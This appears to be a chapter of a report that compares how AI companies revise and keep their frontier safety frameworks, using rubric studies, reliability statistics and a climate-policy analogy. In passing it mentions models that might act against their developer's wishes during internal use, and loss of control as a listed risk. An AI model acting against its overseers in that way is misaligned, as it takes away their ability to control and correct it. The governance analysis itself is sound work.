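
Other companies' revisions have strengthened some provisions and weakened others. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained more clearly how test results lead to safeguards. An online commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed this and the new attention to models that might act against the company's wishes during internal use. But it objected that the framework did not specify how much assurance the safeguards had to provide, and so "isn't much of a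 commitment".

Google DeepMind's changes are similarly mixed. Google DeepMind (2025) said its September 2025 revision sharpened the definitions of the most critical threats. In April 2026, the company added a lower tier of "tracked" capabilities, for harm that is significant but not severe. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers nevertheless judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the commitments to pause in earlier versions. Meta added loss of control to its list of risks in April 2026, but the reviewers found that it had also retreated from its commitment to pause.

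New laws have complicated matters by leading some companies to write a second document. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the EU, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic's separate compliance framework covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, whereas its voluntary policy reserves the word "catastrophic" for much more extreme events. Anyone checking what Anthropic has promised must first find out which document the promise is in, and only a breach of the compliance framework is likely to lead to a fine.

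### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause alone

Anthropic's revision is the most contested. Version 2.2 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If a model in training became too capable for Anthropic's security measures, the company would pause training until they caught up, regardless of what anyone else did.

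Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates recommendations for the whole industry from the less ambitious measures Anthropic will take by itself. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. In cases where it would previously have paused, Anthropic now promises to consider pausing, depending partly on its rivals.

When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) argued that the original policy had not worked as hoped. Tests had often failed to settle whether a model was dangerous, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and no company could put the strongest safeguards in place alone. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development.

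The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were not persuaded. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute urged the company to restore the pledge. The reviewers still considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed of those they graded.

Anthropic's argument about rivals is coherent, but the company could equally have made it in 2023, when it promised to pause. A pledge to pause matters most when other developers will not, because if every developer agreed to stop, no company would need to promise in advance. The institute found the same condition in newer statements supporting a pause from Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind. Each would stop only if well-funded competitors in several countries, including China, also stopped and could verify one another's compliance.

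However, if Anthropic's managers had already concluded that they would not pause alone, the new text is more truthful than the old one, and outsiders have lost only a false assurance. Anthropic also added measures that outsiders can check. It now publishes reports on the risks of its systems every three to six months. When a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must explicitly approve.

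The revision moved Anthropic's framework further from the Seoul pledge, which makes no exception for what competitors do, but it may have made the company more likely to keep its own promises.

### Telling adaptation from weakening

The Seoul text, as AGORA reproduces it, lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons, so a revision is not in itself a breach. An outsider can check fairly easily whether the company recorded and explained the change.

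Anthropic documents its revisions well. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, includes a changelog going back to the first version in September 2023. But a changelog includes only what the company thought worth mentioning, so it is better to compare the old and new texts directly. The Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic's 2026 policy with a "positive change" for promising a third-party review of procedural compliance about once a year, but METR's excerpts show an almost identical sentence in the May 2025 version.

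An explanation has to address the provision that changed. A company that loosens its rule on pausing and writes only that "the science has evolved" has published a reason without justifying the change. Microsoft expects the text of its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to be "revised significantly over time", which makes this gap easy to overlook. That statement gives notice that revisions will come, but it doesn't explain any particular one.

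The kind of evidence behind a change matters more. If a company replaces a biology test with a harder one because its last three models all got full marks, it is acting on evidence about the test, and outsiders can look up the scores. If it drops the test because a rival doesn't use it, it is responding to the market, and its own model is as dangerous as before. Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0 are mixed. The difficulty of interpreting tests is evidence about measurement, while slow governments and less careful rivals are evidence about what a pause would achieve.

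The timing of a revision can raise suspicion even when the other checks do not. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied a stricter set of protections. The revision narrowed those protections so that they no longer had to stop theft by some sophisticated insiders. Anthropic disclosed the change in its changelog and may have had good technical reasons for it, but a rule that becomes easier to meet just before its first use deserves closer scrutiny than one that changes at another time.

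The timing of a revision can also mislead. Anthropic released Version 3.0 a few weeks before it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit software flaws. The company limited the model to selected organisations, though the timing might have suggested that it had revised its framework to allow a general release.

The most direct test of a revision is to apply the old rule to the next model. If version 2.2 would have required a pause and version 3.0 did not, the revision had a practical effect, whatever the company's reasons. If both versions lead to the same decision, only the wording has changed so far. Outsiders can seldom run this test alone because it depends on internal results, but it is worth asking the company for the answer, since it would be hard to give a misleading one without misstating specific facts.

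### Later summits

Companies' frameworks were due by the Paris summit, so it was the natural occasion to ask which companies had kept their promise. The closing statement only noted the voluntary commitments made at the earlier summits. The summit also did not produce the shared risk thresholds that 27 governments had hoped to propose there.

India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where AI companies, including several Seoul signatories, agreed to the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The companies will share anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use AI, to help governments plan for its effects on jobs and skills, and will improve the testing of models in more languages and cultural settings. Both aims are worthwhile, particularly for countries whose languages AI developers have neglected, but neither concerns severe risks, thresholds or pausing, and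 a Seoul signatory could sign without having published the framework that was due a year earlier.

Neither summit issued a public list of which signatories had met the Seoul deadline. Three non-profits, the Midas Project, METR and the Future of Life Institute, did the counting, but they cannot require companies to answer them. The institute sent its 2026 survey to seven Seoul signatories, and xAI and Mistral AI did not reply.

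## Studies that score signatories against one rubric

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments never agreed how anyone should measure them, so an outsider who wants to compare them has to supply the yardstick. Several groups have done so with a rubric. Building one takes six steps:

1. Choose a benchmark, which may be the signatories' own promise or a standard from somewhere else.
2. Break the benchmark into criteria narrow enough to score.
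3. Decide what counts as evidence, and gather it.
4. Score every signatory on every criterion.
5. Decide how much each criterion counts.
6. Add up the results.

Signatories have no say in any of these steps, and the choice of benchmark matters most. A company that scores badly against an outside standard can reply that it never agreed to it. If the benchmark is the company's own promise, the company can dispute the assessor's reading of it but can hardly object to the standard. However, the promise may be too weak to be worth much, and a company that keeps it will still get full marks.

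The two most detailed studies used different rubrics. Wang and colleagues scored companies against a promise the companies had made to the White House. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the non-profit SaferAI scored companies against practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, ten months before the Seoul summit, the Biden administration secured eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. President Biden's executive order on AI has since been rescinded, but nobody withdrew the commitments. They included no way to monitor whether companies kept them.

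Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that the 16 companies had met each of 30 yes-or-no indicators by the end of 2024. They searched by hand and with an AI search engine, and reviewed hundreds of documents. They counted only companies' own publications, not leaks or press reports, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
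| Have people attack models to find their weaknesses ("red-teaming") | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Study risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

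The average company satisfied 53% of the 30 indicators. OpenAI came first with 25 (83%), followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. Apple came last with four (13%). All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum on safety, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. None got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did best, meeting two of the three indicators. Companies have good reason not to describe their security in full, since that would help thieves. But Wang and colleagues point out that each indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more.

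The body of the paper also gives a higher average for this commitment, 22.9%. The difference comes from Palantir, which sells data-analysis software and, as far as the researchers know, does not develop frontier models. The detailed score sheet gives Palantir full marks by default because it has no weights to protect, which raises the average to 22.9%. Counting Palantir as the eleventh zero gives 17%. Palantir's overall score is 47% with full marks and 37% with a zero, and both figures appear in the paper.

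Defaults of this kind also explain the 92% for marking AI-generated content. Half the companies made no models that produce sound or images, but Wang and colleagues gave them the points anyway. Anthropic got four points this way. Without the indicators that did not apply to it, it satisfied 20 of 26, or 77%, level with Google instead of ahead. Seven of Palantir's 14 points on the score sheet are defaults.

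The researchers conclude that commitments should fit the signatory's role, because it makes little sense to ask a company without models to guard model weights. They also recommend that commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and that signatories publish a progress report, perhaps six months after signing. As a partial example, they point to a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments and what it has done about each.

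The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. Two of the four indicators on sharing information give companies credit for taking part in the Forum, and all six members received both points. That accounts for up to seven of the 33 percentage points between the groups. The rest of the gap may be because the members have the most advanced models and the most staff to write about them.

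### How often two scorers agreed

Wang and colleagues provide unusually good evidence on whether their scores are reliable, meaning that another careful person would have given the same ones. Two of them separately scored all 480 pairs of companies and indicators, giving a source and a quotation for each, and the whole team then discussed the differences. Before the discussion, the two scorers had agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6%, which the paper calls "substantial agreement".

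That figure needs adjusting, because two people who tossed coins would also agree half the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa makes the adjustment. It measures how far the scorers got from chance agreement (0) towards perfect agreement (1):

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both scorers gave a one 53% of the time, as in the final scores, they would agree by chance in about 50% of cases: 0.53 × 0.53 = 28% where both give a one, plus 0.47 × 0.47 = 22% where both give a zero. Kappa is then (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.51. This is an estimate, since it assumes a rate for the first round of scoring. If both scorers had given a one 65% of the time, kappa would be about 0.46. A common convention describes values from 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate agreement and reserves "substantial" for higher ones.

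The final scores are probably more consistent than this, because the researchers sharpened their criteria as disagreements came up. But some of the 480 judgements were nearly automatic, such as whether a company belonged to the consortium, so the scorers probably agreed less often on the indicators that needed thought.

Some of the published judgements are hard to reconcile. Adobe got no point for advancing AI safety research, because the researchers did not count its work on fairness as safety research. OpenAI got the point for writing its Preparedness Framework, which is a policy. OpenAI does publish safety research and probably deserves the point, but a reader would struggle to apply the stated reasoning to a new company.

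The two scorers disagreed on 117 pairs, about seven for each company, and each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points. Many of those disagreements would cancel out in a company's total, but small differences in rank still mean little. OpenAI leads Anthropic by one indicator, and Anthropic lost a point because its policy described tools for controlling access without specifying that they covered model weights. A more generous scorer would have given Anthropic the point, and the two companies would have tied. No plausible rescoring would close the gap of 21 indicators between OpenAI and Apple.

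The paper publishes all 480 scores with reasons, so readers who disagree with a score can change it and see how that affects the results.

### SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks

SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* in December 2025, and a later version adds notes on changes since then. The study's benchmark is a proposal from earlier in 2025 by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, and colleagues. The proposal adapts risk management from older industries to AI. SaferAI reasons that regulators, investors and the public may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from an airline or a nuclear plant. It calls the benchmark aspirational and does not claim that any AI company could meet it today.

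The 65 criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks. Each criterion has a checklist. One criterion, for example, is whether the company has set out the maximum risk it will accept for each kind of danger, perhaps as a number of deaths for chemical weapons or an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks.

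SaferAI's scale has seven levels, including 0% for a criterion that the framework does not mention, 25% for sparse details, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. A sentence with "we may consider" scores lower than one with "we will". Where a company can meet the same goal in two ways, SaferAI uses the higher score, so a company can do its own rigorous testing or have outsiders do it.

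| Heading | Highest score | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 32% (OpenAI) | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 28% (OpenAI) | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 41% (Anthropic) | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% (Anthropic) | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% (Anthropic) | 18% | 54% |

OpenAI came a close second with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The scores are low partly because whole topics are missing. No company scored more than 10% on having a process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed, and all of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. More than half of the companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score was also zero for having an executive whose job is to manage risk.

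The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision found among its peers on every criterion. Suppose one company scores 75% for its risk officer and 0% for its audits, and another scores 10% and 50%. If the two criteria count equally, the companies' overall scores are 37.5% and 30%. The ceiling is 62.5%, the average of 75% and 50%.

For the real frameworks, the ceiling is three times the median. This is the study's most useful result because it does not depend much on whether nuclear power is a fair comparison. A company that objects to an imported standard will find it harder to object to a provision that a competitor has already published. The ceiling also separates two kinds of gap. In governance, companies could copy many provisions from one another, but most have not. In risk analysis, even the best provisions combined reach only 39%, which suggests that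 the methods are immature.

Setting the ceiling by taking the best of twelve scores on every criterion has two weaknesses. Each provision suits some company, but a single company might not be able to adopt all of them together. The ceiling is also probably a little too high, because the best scores include any scoring errors that happened to favour a company.

SaferAI's scores are harder to check for reliability than those of Wang and colleagues. One researcher scored the first three headings, a second scored governance, and two others reviewed the results. Nobody rescored the frameworks without seeing the first scores, so there is no rate of agreement between scorers, and a reviewer who sees a score of 25% may be less likely to consider 50%. SaferAI acknowledges that reasonable people could differ over which level a passage deserves. In response, it published a quotation, a reason and a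 suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores, more than 100,000 words in all.

### What a low score means

Even perfectly reliable scores may not measure compliance, because a company can lose points for not disclosing what it did. Salesforce, for instance, scored zero for internal red-teaming even though its own staff had attacked its AI systems in 19 exercises. It got the zero because it had not shown that the exercises covered misuse, societal risks and national security, though they may have covered all three.

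Wang and colleagues argue that it is still fair to judge such prominent public promises on public evidence. SaferAI goes further by treating a framework as deficient if it omits criteria that SaferAI believes companies ought to document, whatever the company does in private. This is a reasonable way to judge a document but a poor basis for a claim about the company's practice, and newspaper readers who see "18%" are likely to take the figure as such a claim.

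High scores can also mislead, because a rubric that covers only frameworks gives a company the same credit whether or not it keeps its promises. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports test results, although it promised in its framework to share them. Grok 4 also exceeded the thresholds for hacking ability in xAI's draft framework, which xAI removed from the final version published the next month. Removing the thresholds could lower xAI's score, because it changed the text, but breaking the promise to share results could not.

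SaferAI's criteria also do not assess whether a promised measure is effective. A company can score well for a precise threshold even if it is so high that no dangerous model would ever cross it, or for promising an audit even if it hires an incompetent auditor.

SaferAI also helped write one of the frameworks it scored, G42's, which came third with 24%, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. SaferAI discloses its role in footnotes. Even if it scored G42 fairly, the score partly reflects how closely G42 followed SaferAI's idea of a good framework, rather than how carefully it manages risk. The overall median would still be 18% without G42.

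The study's scores also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute reports that SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026.

### Grades from a panel of experts

The AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year, relies much more on judgement. Its fourth edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: safety frameworks, risk assessment, current harms, preparation for extreme risks from future AI, governance, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected the evidence and gave it to seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Yi Zeng. Each expert graded the domains closest to their expertise from A+ to F and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the grades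 to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI failed.

The numeric scores are more informative than the letter grades. The Future of Life Institute's tables list OpenAI's 2.28 as a C, although one passage of the full report gives it a C+. The boundary between the two grades is 2.3, so OpenAI would have earned a C+ if two or three reviewers had each raised one of its domain grades by a third of a letter. The institute also said in a headline that one company each from America, China and Europe had failed, but the American one, xAI, missed a D- by 0.05.

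Comparisons with earlier editions have a similar problem. Between the winter and summer editions, OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C and xAI from a D to an F. Over the same period, the institute added two indicators, on serious incidents and on military use of AI, and a new reviewer joined the panel. Either change could lower a company's grade even if the company itself had not changed.

The institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the reviewers agreed. Their comments show at least one disagreement. Some reviewers found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral AI, while others noted that there were no reports of whistleblowers or retaliation at those companies. The same lack of information could justify a low grade or a slightly higher one, and the institute left that decision to each reviewer.

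Unlike the other studies, the index has a way to seek information that companies have not made public. The institute sends them a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered in 2026. It cannot verify the answers, and says it has to assume that official statements are true. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered the survey, so replying itself earns credit. Another is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a halt to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. That indicator measures agreement with a policy position more than safety practice.

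### The scorecard that nobody maintains

Working alone on AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman (2025) listed actions that AI companies could take to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, collected public information on what seven of them were doing, and gave each company a percentage score. His standards were severe. No company scored more than 14% on preparing to prevent catastrophic misuse of more capable future models, or more than 5% on preparing to protect its weights and code from the most capable governments.

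In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post announcing the site's redesign, Stein-Perlman wrote, "I don't feel great about the numbers," and said he saw the site mostly as a collection of information. One reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Stein-Perlman defended the numbers, saying they conveyed real information and were much better than nothing.

In Wang and colleagues' study, a score of 37% means that the company published evidence for 11 of the 30 things it had promised. SaferAI's 34% for Anthropic has a looser meaning, somewhere between sparse and moderate detail measured against an ideal list. It does not mean that Anthropic does a third of what would make its models safe.

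Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025. The scores remain online but become less accurate each time a company revises its framework. The Future of Life Institute still uses his tracking of companies' safety research and adds newer papers itself.

### Where the rubrics disagree

Google DeepMind and Meta show how much depends on the choice of rubric:

| Assessor | What it scored | Google DeepMind | Meta |
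|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence on the White House commitments, to the end of 2024 | 77% (Google as a whole) | 67% |
| SaferAI | The text of the safety framework | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch | Published safety work of all kinds, to 2025 | 20% | 5% |
| Future of Life Institute, overall | 37 indicators, to June 2026 | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |
| Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks only | Four indicators, to June 2026 | C | C- |

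SaferAI scores Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind four times Meta's score. Neither assessment contains an obvious mistake. SaferAI gave Meta the highest mark of the twelve companies for setting out concrete scenarios of how a disaster could happen, and marked Google DeepMind down for having more phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary" in its framework. AI Lab Watch also gave credit for what companies did outside their frameworks. It gave Google DeepMind 26% for planning for dangerous capabilities and 13% for sharing information about risks, and gave Meta 0% for both.

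SaferAI concludes, correctly, that such assessments complement each other because they measure different things, but this only helps readers who know what each one measures. Somebody choosing between job offers from the two companies would probably care more about what the companies do than about how firmly they word their policies, so SaferAI's ranking is less useful to them. The ranking is more useful to a regulator who wants to know what it could hold each company to.

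Agreement between rubrics can mislead as well, because the assessors borrow from each other. For its grades on safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's list of indicators and much of its evidence, and left only the scoring to its own panel. Their shared ranking of Anthropic first and OpenAI second is therefore weaker confirmation than two separate investigations would provide. Even with shared material, the two assessors agreed much less on marks than on the order of the companies. The panel gave Anthropic's framework a B-, while SaferAI gave an earlier version 34%.

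Comparing Wang and colleagues' scores with SaferAI's is a better test because the two studies used different benchmarks, documents and scorers. Eight companies appear in both. Wang and colleagues rank them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta (tied), Nvidia and Cohere. SaferAI ranks them Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, Amazon and Microsoft (tied), Nvidia and Cohere. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is about 0.86. That figure is rough with only eight companies, but such close agreement would be unlikely if the scores were mostly noise.

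OpenAI and Anthropic therefore differ from Nvidia and Cohere in some real way. The difference may be how much they care about safety, how many people they employ to write about it, or what kind of business they are in, since a firm that sells chips or serves corporate customers has less reason to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes. Both studies scored documents that the companies wrote themselves, so all three explanations fit the results equally well.

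## Comparing signatories without a common metric

SaferAI places Anthropic first among its twelve companies with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. A reader who accepts every one of its scores can still reverse that order, because the total also depends on how much each of the four headings counts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* weights them evenly. Anthropic scores 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance, while OpenAI scores 32%, 28%, 38% and 35%. If governance counts half as much as each of the others, the averages become:

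- Anthropic: (26 + 21 + 41 + ½ × 49) / 3.5 = 32%
- OpenAI: (32 + 28 + 38 + ½ × 35) / 3.5 = 33%

The two companies tie when governance makes up about 19% of the total instead of 25%.

Governance can reasonably be given either heavy or light weight when comparing frameworks. Rules on who decides and who checks affect whether a company carries out the rest of its framework, which is a reason to weight them heavily. But a company can copy committees and risk officers from any bank, and they achieve little if its staff are testing for the wrong danger. Reading the frameworks more closely would not settle which weighting is right, so it helps to know which comparisons come out the same under either.

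### Rankings that hold whatever the weights

One signatory dominates another if it scores at least as well on every dimension and better on at least one. The dominant signatory ranks higher under any weights that give every dimension some importance. The table applies this test to SaferAI's scores.

| Company | Identifying | Analysing | Treating | Governance | Dominates | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
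| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 9 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 9 | 0 |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 5 | 1 |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 2 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 2 | 2 |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 2 | 3 |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 0 | 2 |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 2 | 3 |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 0 | 5 |
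| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 0 | 6 |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 0 | 8 |

Anthropic and OpenAI each dominate nine of the other eleven companies, but neither dominates the other. Anthropic does not dominate Meta, which scores higher on analysing risks, and OpenAI does not dominate G42, which scores higher on governance. Since Anthropic, OpenAI or both dominate each of the other ten companies, nobody who accepts the scores could rank any of those ten first. But G42 comes second if only governance counts, and Meta comes second if only risk analysis does. Depending on the weights, xAI, Magic, Naver or Cohere could come last.

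The test settles 33 of the 66 pairs. It would settle only about one pair in eight if a company's four scores were unrelated, so companies that do well under one heading tend to do well under the others. Among the ten companies below the leaders, it settles only 15 of 45 pairs, so most of the order in the middle of SaferAI's ranking depends on giving the four scores equal weight.

Dominance doesn't account for the size of a gap. Google DeepMind ties with xAI on two headings and beats it by 22 points on risk treatment, but doesn't dominate it because xAI is four points ahead on governance. A reader would have to weight governance more than five and a half times as heavily as risk treatment to prefer xAI, and few would. By contrast, Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind disappears once risk treatment counts about 1.4 times as much as each of the other headings. Reporting the weight at which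 a ranking flips is therefore more informative than reporting only that it can flip.

The test still depends on the weights SaferAI chose for the 65 criteria inside the four headings, and very few rankings would survive if readers could change those too. Cohere gets 25% for having something like a risk officer, while OpenAI gets zero, so OpenAI does not dominate even Cohere, which comes last overall, when the two are compared criterion by criterion. The test is also sensitive to small scoring errors. Anthropic and Google DeepMind tie at 21% on analysis, and one more point for Google DeepMind would end Anthropic's dominance.

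### A signatory against its own earlier text

Comparing a company's new text with its old one avoids much of the argument over how to weight different commitments, because the company's business and most of the document usually stay the same. In its February 2025 framework, xAI committed to having outside testers attack its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it "may also provide" outside testers or government agencies with unredacted versions of its publications. A reader can see that xAI promised less on outside testing without deciding how much such testing matters compared with risk officers.

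The dominance test also applies to revisions, where a clear improvement strengthens at least one provision and weakens none. Few revisions are that simple. Anthropic's version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause unilaterally but added regular risk reports, so whether it was an improvement depends on how much a reader values each.

The comparison shows the direction of change but not the level, and it can be unfair to companies that began with precise rules. If company A, from the earlier example, shortens its tests from 30 days to 25, anyone can see that it has weakened its commitment, but company B, which promised only the testing it considered appropriate, can halve its testing without changing its written rules. SaferAI similarly argues that once a company writes down the maximum risk it will accept, outsiders can see whether it later loosens that limit.

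### Promises that apply to some signatories and not others

Comparisons also go wrong when a commitment doesn't apply to some of the companies that made it. In the White House study, the 92% average for marking AI-generated sound and images included default points for eight companies whose models produce neither. Wang and colleagues give an average of 84% for the other eight companies, six of which got full marks, while Apple got none. The lower figure is a fairer measure of how well companies keep this commitment, though marking AI-generated content is still the best-kept of the eight commitments.

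Removing promises that don't apply can also change the ranking. Cohere satisfied 13 of the study's 30 indicators (43%) and Adobe 11 (37%), but four of Cohere's points were for marking sound and images, which its models do not produce. Without those four indicators, Cohere satisfied nine of 26 (35%), while Adobe, which makes an image generator, stays at 37%. That gap is too small to mean much, but Cohere no longer leads. If the researchers had instead counted the four indicators as failures, Cohere would have scored 30%.

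It is sometimes hard to tell whether a commitment applies to a signatory. The security commitment covers model weights that are proprietary or unreleased. Meta, which scored zero, published the weights of its main models, so it only had to protect them before release. Excusing Meta from the whole commitment would be too generous, but holding it to the same standard as OpenAI would be too strict.

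If signatories decide which commitments apply to them, as they do under New Zealand's Algorithm Charter, they can excuse themselves. Where the shared text doesn't settle which commitments apply, outsiders can at least rely on facts that signatories don't control, such as whether a company sells an image generator.

### Could an outsider predict the decision?

An assessor can also ask how much a document reveals about what its author will do. SaferAI concluded that companies' vague wording makes their decisions difficult to predict, and that the frameworks may work better as tools for a company's own learning than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account. It reached this conclusion by reading the documents, but an assessor could test it directly:

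1. Write a set of situations, for example one in which a model crosses the company's threshold for biological weapons, its safeguards fail a test, and a rival has just released a similar model.
2. Give several readers the framework and ask each of them whether the company would release the model, delay it or stop work on it.
3. Measure how often the readers agree.
4. When a real case comes up, compare the predictions with what the company did.

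Frameworks can be compared by whether their readers make the same predictions about what a company will do. Suppose company A's framework requires 30 days of testing even if a rival launches first. If a rival launches on day 20, readers should all predict ten more days of testing, while readers of company B's framework can only guess. This test doesn't require weighting criteria or defining an ideal framework, and it works on very different documents, such as a welfare agency's policy and an AI company's.

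The situations have to be difficult, because AI companies release most of the models they finish. If a company releases 19 out of 20, a reader who always answers "release" will be right 95% of the time without reading the framework. The framework is informative only if it helps readers identify the model the company doesn't release.

A company can also be predictable without being safe. For example, a company that promised to release every model regardless of the test results would be perfectly predictable. A company with a strict rule and an unpredictable chief executive could do well in step 3 and badly in step 4, and that gap would be evidence about how well the company follows its rule.

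### How the Paris Agreement turns pledges into tonnes

Climate policy has the best-developed method of comparing signatories that set their own rules. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target for greenhouse gases. It must submit a new target every five years and report on it, but faces no penalty for missing it. The agreement resembles the Seoul commitments in these respects, except that countries report in a common unit.

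National climate targets come in forms that readers cannot compare directly. Suppose two countries each emit 500 million tonnes a year. One pledges to cut emissions by 40%, to 300 million tonnes. The other pledges to cut emissions per dollar of economic output by 45%, a type of target that India has adopted. If its economy doubles by the target date, it will emit 500 × 0.55 × 2 = 550 million tonnes, a rise of 10%. If its economy grows by 50%, it will emit about 413 million tonnes, a fall of 17%. The 45% pledge is weaker in both cases, and an outsider needs only a growth forecast to work that out.

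Outsiders can do this because countries also use common methods to report their emissions. To estimate emissions from coal, for example, a government multiplies the amount burned by a standard factor. A million tonnes of ordinary hard coal produces about 2.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, whoever burns it. Governments enter the results in common tables, and anyone with coal sales figures can check them. Estimates for forests are much less certain.

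Carbon dioxide equivalent, the common unit for greenhouse gases, still depends on weights. Countries agreed to count a tonne of methane as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, based on its warming effect over a century. Over 20 years the figure would be about 84, which would make countries with many cattle or leaking gas wells look much worse. The choice is as debatable as the weight on governance in SaferAI's rubric, but governments made it once for everybody, so assessors don't each have to make their own.

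Teams of technical experts review the reports, but the rules forbid them to judge whether a country's target is adequate, so outside groups do that. Climate Action Tracker, a project run by research organisations, rates countries' targets and policies. The UN Environment Programme adds up the pledges each year to estimate how far the world will warm if countries keep them. It can add them up because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever a country emits it.

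Countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement together fall well short of its temperature goals, and most countries missed the February 2025 deadline for new targets. But the UN keeps a public register of the targets, so outsiders could see immediately which countries were late. The Seoul AI commitments had a deadline in the same month but no such register.

### What could play the part of tonnes for AI

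A unit for AI would need three properties that make tonnes useful. It would have to mean the same thing at every company, outsiders would have to be able to check it, and a higher figure would have to mean more danger. Nobody has found a unit with all three.

Of the possible common metrics, computing power is the easiest to measure, since it depends on how many chips a company runs and for how long. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that better software lets developers reach the same ability with less computing. A limit that catches the most capable models this year could therefore miss equally capable ones next year.

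Epoch AI has built an index of AI capability, on which the most capable models improve by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the distance between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Such an index can rank models, but nobody knows how much extra danger a unit represents, or whether a unit near the top of the scale matters as much as one near the bottom.

Anthropic has proposed measuring what happens inside companies. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures are closer to the risks people worry about, but outsiders cannot check them from public data.

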